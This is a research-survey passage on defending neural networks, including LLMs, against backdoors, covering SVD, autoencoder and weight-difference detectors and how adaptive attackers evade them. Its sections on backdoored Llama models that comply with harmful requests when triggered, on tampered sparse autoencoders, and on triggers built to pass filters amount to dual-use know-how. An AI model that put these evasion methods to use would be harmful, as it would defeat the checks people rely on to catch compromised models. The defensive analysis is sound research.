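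They also found that the share of poisoned examples a defender catches is a poor guide to whether the backdoor survives. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples are poisoned and the defender deletes 150, including 90 of the poisoned ones. She has caught 90% of the poison, but 10 of the remaining 850 examples, or about 1.2%, are still poisoned. In these code models, 1% poison was enough for a perfect attack. The bird class in CIFAR-10 had about the same share of poison left after deletion, but the backdoor disappeared. How much poison a defender can safely leave therefore depends heavily on the network and the trigger.

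In a smaller test, the defence worked less well on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer language model for code. With 1% poisoning and the usual ten directions, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time with the adaptive trigger and 100% of the time with the other two. With 50 directions, the success rate fell to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and 50% for the grammatical one, but stayed at 100% for the fixed one. These figures are probably rough, because Le and colleagues' test sets contained the same share of triggered inputs as the training data. Judging by percentages such as 12.5% and 50%, there seem to have been very few triggered inputs at the 1% level.

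### Using flagged examples to unlearn a backdoor

Deleting examples works only if someone can collect them in one place and retrain. In federated learning, many clients train a shared network on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, so the server never receives the examples. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) uses spectral signatures in this setting.

Each client flags examples with high spectral scores. It also splits each class's activations into two clusters and flags the examples in the smaller one. The client then trains a small generator network to produce images like the flagged ones, and the server averages the clients' generators. After training, the server generates 1,000 of these images and trains the shared network to give every class the same probability on them. It also trains the network on 500 clean images with their correct labels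 to preserve accuracy on clean data.

Wehbi and colleagues tested this with 20% to 40% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 4.0% and clean accuracy from 81.7% to 77.9%. On road signs, the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 3.9% and accuracy from 96.2% to 91.2%.

The spectral scores seem to help mainly with accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 5.8% and clean accuracy 70.7% without the scores, compared with 5.3% and 77.0% without the clustering. How much either method helps remove the backdoor is less clear. Splitting a class into two clusters always produces a smaller cluster, so even a client whose images are all clean flags some of them. Wehbi and colleagues didn't try training the generators on randomly chosen images, which would have shown whether finding the poison matters.

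They also assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the procedure, which includes honestly training a generator on the flagged images. A client that wanted to protect its backdoor would have an obvious reason to deviate from the procedure.

### Filtering the activations of a finished network

Someone who downloads a network has no poisoned dataset to clean, but may be able to change the network. *Neural Polarizer* (2023) adds a linear layer between two existing layers and leaves the other weights unchanged. It is named after the optical filter that blocks light of one orientation and lets the rest through.

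If the defender knew that a trigger always pushes the activations along a unit vector v, she could use the layer

h → h − (v·h)v

which removes everything along v. In the first version of the speed-limit example, v is the second axis, so the poisoned activation (1, 5) becomes (1, 0). The clean activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 0), which does no harm if the later layers rely on the first coordinate. This is an SVD-style projection inside the network, where training has already amplified the trigger.

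Since the defender doesn't know v, she has to learn the layer from a small set of clean inputs. She searches for changes to these inputs that make the network give a wrong answer, and trains the new layer to restore the right one. The changes stand in for the unknown trigger, much like the invented triggers that Do and colleagues used to train their adversarial filter. Learning a single layer requires less data than adjusting the whole network, and the layer is less able to memorise the few clean inputs.

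A fixed linear layer treats every input the same way. If a trigger pushes activations in a direction that the network also uses to recognise some class, the layer can't remove the trigger without damaging that class. A 2025 version uses a class-conditional filter, which depends on the label the backdoored network predicts. For a triggered input, that label is normally the attacker's target. If the target is the speed-limit class, the filter can remove the direction from inputs classified as speed-limit signs and keep it for those classified as stop signs. This doesn't help if the network uses the same direction to recognise genuine speed-limit signs.

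### Truncating the weights

*Clean & Compact* (2024) applies SVD to the network's weights and needs no data at all. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, which SVD writes as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Truncation keeps the terms with the largest singular values and deletes the rest. By the Eckart–Young theorem, this gives the closest matrix to W of the chosen rank. Truncation also makes the network smaller, because the defender can store the remaining terms as two thin matrices.

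Truncation removes a backdoor if the backdoor depends on the deleted terms and clean classification doesn't. Suppose a layer has singular values 3, 2 and 0.1, and clean inputs have components of about 1 along each direction. The third term contributes about 0.1 to the output. If a trigger raises the third component to 50, that term contributes 5, more than either of the others normally does. Keeping only the first two terms removes this contribution and hardly changes the output for clean inputs.

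If the trigger acts along the first direction instead, truncation preserves it. A singular value of the weights measures how strongly the layer responds to a direction, but not whether clean inputs ever use it. Tran and colleagues' explanation of spectral signatures suggests that networks often respond strongly to triggers. If so, the backdoor may depend on the largest terms. Defenders can't determine this from the weights alone, and they face the same limitation when they take the SVD of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights.

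Choosing the rank involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of dimensions for projection. A defender with no data can't measure how the rank affects either clean accuracy or the backdoor. With a small clean test set, she could lower the rank until clean accuracy begins to fall, but she still wouldn't know whether the backdoor was gone.

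## Do autoencoders and SVD expose triggers in language models?

A defender who has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can use an SVD of the difference to flag most prompts that contain a trigger, even without knowing what the trigger is. Sparse autoencoders have mostly helped researchers study triggers they already knew. Both methods use the network's internals because reconstructing the input, as defences for image models do, works poorly for text.

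### Why text is hard to rebuild

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An image autoencoder can make a trigger fainter, but a token can't be faint because it is either in the text or not. Small mistakes can also matter more in text. A photograph can lose a lot of fine detail and still show a stop sign, but removing the word "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning.

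A trigger can also consist entirely of ordinary language. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested rare tokens, natural phrases and a particular sentence style as triggers in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* Reconstruction might remove a rare token, but a clean subspace would probably preserve a phrase whose words all occur in the calibration data, as one did with the missing brick in Breakout. A style trigger has no particular word to remove, so the defender would have to rewrite the sentence.

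Activations are easier to work with. Each layer of a language model adds its output to the residual stream, a vector of numbers kept for each token. These numbers vary continuously, so a defender can measure, project or reconstruct them much like pixels. Training may also have made the trigger stand out in the activations, and spectral signatures rely on this.

### Sparse codes

A bottleneck autoencoder has a small code, so that it loses whatever is unusual. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much larger than its input, but only a few entries are active at once. Its purpose is to separate the features in an activation, including unusual ones. For an activation r, it computes

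z = σ(W₁(r − b))

r̂ = W₂z + b

where σ sets most entries of the code z to zero. Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction in the space of activations, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly the feature is present. The reconstruction r̂ is a sum of a few columns, as with *CLEANN*'s dictionary, but a trained encoder computes the weights instead of a search.

For example, suppose each activation is one of three two-dimensional unit vectors, 120 degrees apart, that represent three equally common topics. The variance is the same in every direction, so SVD can't single out any of the topics. An SAE can have one code entry per topic, equal to the activation's coordinate along that topic's vector, with negative values set to zero. An activation for the first topic has coordinates 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three vectors, so its code is (1, 0, 0), which identifies the topic and reproduces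 the activation exactly.

An SAE may have no feature for a trigger that was missing from its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, say that such a feature can't exist by definition. They cite a benchmark in which SAEs detected concepts with an F1 score of 0.702 when half the examples contained the concept and 0.239 when 1% did. But F1 falls as a concept becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same. A detector that catches 70% of positive examples and raises a false alarm on 30% of the others has an F1 of 0.70 when half the examples are positive and about 0.04 when 1% are.

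### Locating a known trigger

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the training data more directly, using Gaperon, a family of English–French language models trained with harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the model continue an English prompt in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

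Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used activations from the residual stream, from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and from the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In the larger model, they compared these three sites most closely at layer 15, about halfway through, and also examined layer 26. They trained more SAEs on the residual stream throughout both models.

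To find features that detect a trigger, they compared activations at the trigger's last token with activations on ordinary text and on requests for translation. Without the translation requests, they might have mistaken a feature that responds to French in general for one that detects the trigger. At layer 15, all three sites had features that separated triggered prompts from the rest with an F1 of about 1, at least when triggered examples made up 1% of the SAE's training data.

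They then tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour. In an ablation test, they set selected features to zero and gave the model the resulting reconstruction. In a steering test, they added a feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger. The table shows how often the larger model switched language in strong runs on the residual stream at layer 15.

| Test | French | German |
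|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts, full SAE reconstruction | 82% | 92% |
| Triggered prompts, selected features removed | 3% | 0% |
| Prompts without a trigger, one feature added | 89% | 0% |

Features from the attention and feed-forward blocks had little effect. One attention feature detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0, but adding it produced French only 1% of the time, and removing the selected features didn't suppress the switch to French. A feature can reliably detect a trigger even if the behaviour doesn't depend on that feature. Earlier studies of Gaperon found that the French trigger's signal travels through the residual stream, which would explain why interventions worked best there.

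In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%. The switching rate rose from 71% to 77% when the selected features were removed. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect the choice of French rather than the trigger that caused it.

They suggest that adding German features failed because less than 1% of the models' training text was German. Another of their results casts doubt on this explanation: an SAE trained without any triggers contained a feature that made the model switch to German on 93% of ordinary prompts. A single direction can therefore be enough to produce German, but the features chosen for their link to the trigger didn't include a suitable one.

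SAEs trained without triggers also contained good detectors at layer 15, with an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one. Zhong and Raghunathan's claim is therefore too strong, because a trigger can activate features that the SAE learned from other text. But Antoun and colleagues needed triggered prompts to identify those features, and they used their knowledge of both triggers to choose which token to examine. Their study shows where a known trigger acts but doesn't show how to discover an unknown one. The reported figures are also the best from many SAEs, and a defender without triggered prompts couldn't tell which SAE to pick.

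In the trigger-free SAEs that were best at producing French and German, reconstruction alone reduced the trigger's success to 16% and 0%. Antoun and colleagues excluded these SAEs from the ablation test because little was left to ablate, but the result may interest a defender, since a sanitiser should remove the trigger's effect. At layer 26, however, trigger-free SAEs left the success rates at 75% and 92%. The successful reconstructions may also have lost information needed for ordinary text, so this isn't yet evidence of a practical defence.

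### Suppressing features without knowing the trigger

Zeng and colleagues tried a defence that doesn't require the trigger. The defender has a small set of clean inputs and a set of inputs she wants to protect. She gives each SAE feature the score

|m − m₀| / (s₀ + ε)

where m is the feature's average activation on the protected inputs, m₀ and s₀ are its average and standard deviation on the clean ones, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. She then replaces the activations of the highest-scoring features with values from a reference model.

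The defence changes only these features. It adds back whatever part of the activation the SAE failed to reconstruct, whereas a bottleneck autoencoder removes that part. Adding it back protects the model's ordinary performance, but any part of the trigger's effect that the SAE misses reaches the later layers unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues tested three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the reference was the original pretrained model, the attack success rate on news classification and film reviews fell from over 90% to at most 15.2%. On a third task, refusing harmful requests, the highest rate was 28.2%. Clean accuracy was at most 4.1 points below that of a model without a backdoor. When the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, the highest attack success rate was 15.4%, but a defender who already had a clean model for the task would have little reason to keep the backdoored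 one.

The score also depends on how many of the protected inputs contain the trigger. In one backdoored model, a feature's average activation was 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. The average shifts by 13.7 if every protected input has the trigger, but by only about 0.014 if one in 1,000 has it, and ordinary differences between two sets of texts could easily hide a shift that small. The method therefore looks more suitable for a batch of inputs that someone already suspects than for everyday traffic. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success rate they could reach without much loss of clean accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate.

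Their analysis of the features, which did use the trigger, suggests why some defences work only against certain attacks. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels, while a clean-label attack adds it only to examples that already have the label the attacker wants. With dirty labels, 47% of the most influential features were active mainly when the backdoored model received the trigger. With clean labels, the largest group (46%) consisted mostly of features that also took part in ordinary processing, which makes them harder to remove without side effects.

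This fits the results for other defences on the Llama model. BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success of dirty-label attacks to about 17% and 16% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, while RepGuard did roughly the reverse. The exact comparison needs checking because Zeng and colleagues' tables for these defences list the same undefended success rates for all three models, while their main results give different rates for each.

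### What fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method, WeightWatch, uses the weights instead of an SAE. A backdoor added during fine-tuning must depend on the difference between the weights before and after. WeightWatch uses SVD to split the change in each weight matrix W into terms σuvᵀ, as *Clean & Compact* does with the weights themselves. Repeated training on one input changes W by a single such term, because every gradient step changes W only along that input's direction v. If the input contains a trigger, an unusual component along the term's output direction u can later reveal the trigger.

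An SVD of the fine-tuned weights alone would mix this change with everything the model had learned before. WeightWatch subtracts the original weights and then works as follows:

1. Compute the weight difference for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream.
2. Keep the 20 leading output directions u of each matrix.
3. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation.
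4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside one of these ranges.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions. If ordinary tokens have cosine similarities between −0.1 and 0.2 with some direction, and a token in a new prompt has a similarity of 0.6, the detector flags the prompt.

Zhong and Raghunathan also derive an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. After n − 1 clean inputs, the next clean input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 45,000 inputs, the limit is 4.4%. The measured rates were lower, perhaps because one unusual input often falls outside several ranges.

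The table shows results for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. LoRA restricts fine-tuning to a low-rank change of the weights.

| Fine-tuning | Trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
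| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of those three words | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One made-up word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two made-up words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two made-up words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
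| Poisoned human feedback | One unusual string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan say that the method flags 93% to 100% of triggered completions across all nine set-ups, but one figure in their table is 66.7%. They attribute this low figure to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary chats used for calibration. Common words can't be the whole explanation, because when they repeated the test with three unusual words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 52.5% but the share flagged by the end was only 69.7%.

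The tests with all weights are not very demanding, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. An attacker who poisons 1% of a large dataset may produce a backdoor outside the 20 leading directions. The models with poisoned human feedback are a better test, since their fine-tuning also included ordinary safety training. On those five models, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts before the model answered. BEAT, a detector that uses only the model's responses, caught 0.3% to 32% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

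The method needs the weights from before fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan tried it without them on the same five models. It flagged every triggered completion on two models but only 7%, 43% and 45% on the other three, even with an allowed false-alarm rate of about 10%. The defence is therefore unreliable for a user who doesn't know which model the supplier started from or can't get its weights.

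The defender also needs ordinary prompts that don't contain the trigger, since a triggered prompt would widen the normal ranges. The published algorithm widens the ranges after every alarm, so a second prompt with the same trigger might pass. She could avoid this by leaving the ranges fixed until someone has checked the alarm. The reported rates are only for triggers the detector hasn't seen, so they don't measure how often it catches a repeated one.

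### Backdoors in the sparse autoencoder

Most users don't train their own SAEs and may download someone else's. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an altered SAE can make a language model behave as an attacker chooses, even though the model's weights are unchanged. This is possible when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activation, as in Antoun and colleagues' ablation tests.

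In experiments with three language models, the altered SAEs made the models insert a harmless extra line into the code they wrote. This worked on 50% to 99% of test problems, depending on the model and layer. A version meant to insert the line only when the prompt contained a particular cue was much less reliable. It worked almost perfectly at some early layers of one model, but in most configurations it often missed the cue or inserted the line without it.

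Several standard measures of SAE quality hardly changed. One is how much of the language model's predictive performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation. In two of the models, this changed by at most about half a percentage point in the layers tested. In the third, Qwen, it fell from 77% to 60% at one layer, which a careful user might notice. Ahlers and colleagues altered only the part of the SAE that turns the code back into an activation, so the features that respond to a given activation stayed the same, and someone who inspected only those features would find nothing wrong.

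An SAE that only reads activations can't change the model's output in this way, so the risk is greatest for defences that edit features. Zeng and colleagues' method may be less exposed than full reconstruction, because only the features it edits affect the model. For other uses, Ahlers and colleagues suggest checking where an SAE came from and comparing the model's behaviour with and without it on varied prompts, but they didn't test these checks. The comparison could miss an SAE that responds to a rare cue, for the same reason that testing a classifier on clean images misses a backdoor.

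## What can an attacker who knows the defence do?

An attacker who knows that the defender filters the network's inputs can look for a trigger that the filter lets through. She might also supply the filter herself, or build the backdoor so that no practical test of the network can reveal it. Most experiments so far don't cover these cases, because the attacker chose the trigger without regard to the filter.

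### Triggers that reconstruct well

Autoencoder defences assume that the autoencoder, trained on clean inputs, will reconstruct a trigger badly. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, chose triggers for which this assumption is false. In transfer learning, a user downloads a large network, keeps its early layers fixed and trains the rest for a new task. The attacker tampers with the downloaded network. The attack requires the network's weights, some public data similar to the user's, and knowledge of which layers the user will keep fixed, but not the original training data.

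Wang and colleagues searched for a trigger that strongly activates certain neurons and that an autoencoder also reproduces accurately. They compared it with a trigger chosen only for its effect on the neurons. The table shows the attack success rates with an autoencoder in front of the network.

| Data | Trigger chosen with the autoencoder in mind | Trigger chosen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 95.4% | 0% |
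| Faces from another collection | 98.0% | 0% |
| Heart recordings | 93.3% | 45.4% |
| Held-out heart recordings | 97.5% | 33.8% |

On face images, the autoencoder completely stopped the ordinary trigger but gave almost no protection against the one designed to evade it. Wang and colleagues suggest that heart recordings are so noisy that the noise can mask even an ordinary trigger.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate autoencoder for the defender, so the attacker may have designed her trigger against the same autoencoder the defender used, which is the easiest case for her. They also report the same four success rates from the middle column in their tests of pruning and fine-tuning, two defences that alter the network, so it's unclear whether they measured the attack separately against each defence.

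If the autoencoder or SVD reconstructs a trigger accurately, both detection and sanitisation fail, because the residual is small and the network receives almost exactly the input the attacker sent. A backdoor that is very sensitive to small changes could still fail, but reconstruction changes clean images by about the same amount, and the attacker can train the network to respond to reconstructed triggers too.

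SVD projection perfectly reconstructs a trigger that lies inside the clean subspace, like the missing brick in Breakout. Keeping the subspace secret doesn't protect the defender, because SVD involves no random choices and anyone with enough similar data will find much the same leading directions. An autoencoder depends on random starting weights, so a defender could train several and not reveal which one she is using. Researchers tried this approach against adversarial examples in 2017.

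### How MagNet failed

Meng and Chen tested MagNet's detector and repairing autoencoder against an attacker who always knew the classifier, and varied what she knew about the autoencoders. When she didn't know their weights, MagNet classified more than 99% of adversarial digits correctly for nine of the ten attacks. When she did, every adversarial example she made defeated the repairing autoencoder. Meng and Chen weren't surprised, because an autoencoder followed by a classifier is a larger classifier, and an attacker can search for its mistakes as she would with any other.

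One response to an attacker who knows the defence is to train several autoencoders and pick one at random for each input. This raised accuracy under one strong attack from 0% to 80%, provided the attacker didn't know the autoencoders' weights.

In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated the randomised version of MagNet within months. They trained 32 autoencoders, computed images that fooled them, and gave the images to a defender who had trained 16 different ones. The attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 photographs. The changes to the images had to be 37% larger on digits and 50% larger on photographs than without MagNet, but they were still small. Keeping the defender's autoencoders secret added little protection because autoencoders trained on similar data make similar mistakes.

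Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a purifier that uses a generative network instead of an autoencoder. Purifying the adversarial images increased their average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8, so it amplified the attacker's changes. About six months later, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that MagNet also failed against some attackers who didn't know it was there. These attackers measured the size of a change by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels.

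These results don't automatically apply to backdoors. An attacker who makes adversarial examples can compute a new change for every image after the defence is in place. A backdoor attacker has to choose a trigger, or a family of triggers, while she trains the network, which may be before the defender has fitted a filter. But because she trains the network herself, she can teach it to respond to any rare pattern that the filter lets through, instead of having to find mistakes in someone else's classifier. This advantage probably matters more, because she can train copies of the filter, as Carlini and Wagner did, to predict what it will let through.

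### Which backdoor defences have faced such a test?

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence first attack it with full knowledge of how it works, which researchers call an adaptive test. If the defence relies on secret weights, the attack should at least target a copy. A defence passes if the attack fails, although a later and better attack may succeed.

SVD projection fails when the attacker chooses a trigger from inside the clean subspace, and a plain autoencoder failed in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The stronger defences are harder to judge. Attack success rates were low for Do and colleagues' input filters and for the denoising autoencoder in the mobile-phone network, but the triggers were not designed to pass through these defences. The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who trains their own copy of the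 filter.

One result from the *SemPurify* comparison comes closer to an adaptive test. A small patch trained to survive changes to the image got past BDMAE's local repair much more often than an ordinary patch did, though it hardly ever got past the diffusion methods. But it is easier to train a patch to survive changes in general than to survive one particular purifier, and an attacker who had trained the patch against a diffusion model might have got past those methods more often.

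The adversarial filter of Do and colleagues is trained against a kind of adaptive attack, in which a generator keeps producing triggers that the current filter handles badly. But the generator can't change the classifier. A real attacker could find a pattern that the finished filter reproduces and then train a new backdoored classifier to respond to it. Training against the generator therefore doesn't replace testing against an attacker who adapts to the finished filter.

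### Triggers hidden in fine detail

A defence may also rely on the trigger being a visible anomaly, such as a sticker or a patch of static. DEBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition* (Chen and Xu, 2024), hides the trigger in fine detail that a person can't see, and uses SVD differently from the defender.

The defender applies SVD to a whole dataset, with each image as one column of the matrix. Chen and Xu's attack, DEBA, applies it to a single image. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph is a 32 by 32 matrix, which SVD splits into 32 components. The strong components contain the large shapes and the weak ones contain faint detail. DEBA replaces the image's weak components with those from a picture of a cat.

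The attacker has to poison part of the training data but doesn't need to control the training. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 99.5% and 100% across two networks and four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 2% gave a rate above 95%. The similarity score that Chen and Xu report for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5 levels out of 255 in each colour value. To use the backdoor, however, the attacker has to alter the digital image before it reaches the network, so she couldn't attack a car's camera by putting a sticker on a sign.

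According to its abstract, DEBA evades existing defences, but the paper reports no test against any defence. DEBA's effect on an SVD defence can be partly worked out from the mathematics.

A defender might decompose each incoming image and keep only its strong components, but this may not remove what the attacker inserted. For example, a clean two-row "image" with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1) has a strong component with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), and a weak one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The table shows the result when the attacker replaces the weak component and the defender then keeps only the strongest component of the altered image.

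| Inserted component | Triggered image | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (0, 2) | (10, 0) and (0, 2) | (10, 0) and (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) and (0, 0) | (10, 1) and (0, 0) | (10, 1) and (0, 0) |

Truncation removes the insertion in the first row of the table but keeps all of it in the second, because there the inserted component shares a row with the strong component and the two merge. In general, truncation removes only the part of the insertion that is at right angles to both the row patterns and the column patterns of the strong components. If the cat's patterns were random relative to the image's, keeping 16 of 32 components would remove only about a quarter of the trigger's squared length. Truncation probably removes more when the images are real photographs, because fine detail in one photograph tends to be at right angles to large shapes in another.

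The defender also has to guess how many components to discard. DEBA replaces 16 of 32 on CIFAR-10 but 163 of 224 on larger photographs, and discarding that many would also blur clean images.

DEBA replaces an image's faint detail with the cat's, which is the same pattern every time. Projection onto the clean subspace removes whatever part of that pattern lies outside the subspace. Photographs vary much more in brightness and large shapes than in fine detail, so a small subspace would probably exclude most of the cat's detail, along with detail the classifier needs. Bharti and colleagues keep every direction with more than negligible variance. For photographs, that would probably mean keeping nearly every direction, and so nearly the whole trigger.

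The residual is unlikely to reveal DEBA in either case. The attack replaces one photograph's faint detail with another's, so the amount of detail outside the subspace may hardly change. A defender with a small subspace might therefore disable the trigger without detecting the attack.

### An autoencoder with its own backdoor

A defender who downloads an autoencoder has to trust whoever trained it, because an attacker who controls the training can put a backdoor in the autoencoder itself. In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) trained autoencoders that reconstruct clean images normally but produce an image of the attacker's choice when the input contains a coloured square.

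Testing a backdoored autoencoder on clean images reveals little. In one version, the autoencoder turns a triggered face into its negative. Its mean squared error on clean faces was 0.0031, about 0.0004 (roughly 16%) higher than that of an autoencoder without a backdoor. A user with no clean autoencoder for comparison would have no reason to find this error suspicious. On triggered faces, the error between the output and the intended negative was 0.0036, so the autoencoder produced negatives about as accurately as it reconstructed clean faces.

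Salem and colleagues measured only these errors and didn't put the autoencoder in front of a classifier, but the danger to a sanitiser is fairly clear. If the autoencoder turns a stop sign with a yellow square into a speed-limit sign, even a clean classifier will read it as a speed limit. Comparing the output with the input would expose this, because the two images differ so much. To evade a detector, an attacker would instead train the autoencoder to copy triggered inputs accurately, which keeps the residual low.

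The defender's simplest protection is to train the autoencoder herself on unlabelled clean inputs. This is less practical for the large masked autoencoders behind BDMAE, which most users would have to download, as they do the sparse autoencoders that attackers can alter to control a language model. SVD has the advantage that anyone with the calibration data can recompute the clean subspace and check that it matches the one supplied, as long as the eigengap isn't too small. The calibration data must be free of triggers, since contaminated data can put a trigger inside the subspace.

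### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Many defences try to find the backdoor by studying the network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are infeasible to find this way with realistic computing power. They give two constructions, which rely on different cryptographic assumptions.

An attacker can build a backdoor from digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can produce a valid one. For example, the attacker could add a signature check to a network that decides on loan applications. An applicant who has paid her changes a few minor digits of the application so that they form a valid signature, and the network approves the loan. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which this network's output differs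 from the original's. Someone who reads the weights may still notice that the network contains a signature check.

The construction works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Defences that search the network for triggers, including the generator that trains Do and colleagues' adversarial filter, can't find this one. Seeing other people's triggered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one.

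However, a filter that sees only inputs can disable this backdoor without finding the trigger. Changing one digit makes an ordinary signature invalid, so even an inaccurate reconstruction would work if it altered the minor digits. The attacker can respond with an error-correcting code, which keeps the signature readable after small changes. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the backdoor then still works after changes much smaller than the change that inserts the trigger.

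The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose random weights stay fixed while an algorithm trains the output layer. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect this, a defender would have to efficiently solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

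Goldwasser and colleagues' result means that neither spectral signatures nor any other efficient test can detect the backdoor, whereas Qi and colleagues' attacks on latent separability defeated only particular tests. But the result covers a simple type of network that few people would use for photographs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of the hidden layer.

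Undetectable here means that the network looks clean, but the trigger may still be easy to see in the input. In the cosine construction, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so the off-subspace fraction is well defined. If clean inputs lie in a small subspace and the secret vector lies outside it, projecting inputs onto the subspace removes the trigger, even though nobody can tell that the network has a backdoor. An attacker who knew the subspace could probably choose a secret vector inside it, if the subspace had enough dimensions. The proof already allows her to restrict the trigger to a small share of the coordinates.

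Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse smoothing, a defence that averages the network's answers over several noisy copies of the input. For any network, the averaged answers are nearly the same for two inputs if the distance between them is much smaller than the noise. Accuracy stays close to the original if the correct answers also change smoothly. Smoothing therefore protects against small triggers in every direction, whereas projection protects only in certain directions but works there against triggers of any size. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter it makes the network less accurate.

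### When the defender has examples of the trigger

The cosine construction works only if the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only poison data has less power. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that determines which inputs count as triggered, and it affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The network then has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples, labelled as triggered or not, can learn it too by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

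Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule depended on a key designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which the user of a downloaded network usually lacks. It is more useful after an incident, when the user could train a detector like Uddin and colleagues' classifier on recorded inputs. The theorem covers only reconstructing the rule, and a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing the rule.

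### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, study how to remove backdoors without having to detect them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They assume nothing about how the attacker built the network. They do assume that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The defender can't easily check their other assumptions, which concern the correct answers themselves.

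Their definition of a backdoor includes cases that input filters don't address. In one example, a tax authority uses a network to look for fraud, and the network always approves returns from a secret list of people. Nobody adds anything to these returns, so they are clean inputs. An autoencoder or SVD filter that reproduces clean inputs well will pass them on almost unchanged, and the network will approve them. Bharti and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the backdoored policy behaves correctly in every state that clean play can reach.

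Smoothing doesn't solve this problem either. It prevents a small change to the input from changing the answer much, but the attacker can make the network wrong about a chosen input and everything near it. The average of the network's answers for those inputs is then wrong too. An autoencoder that moves an input slightly has the same weakness.

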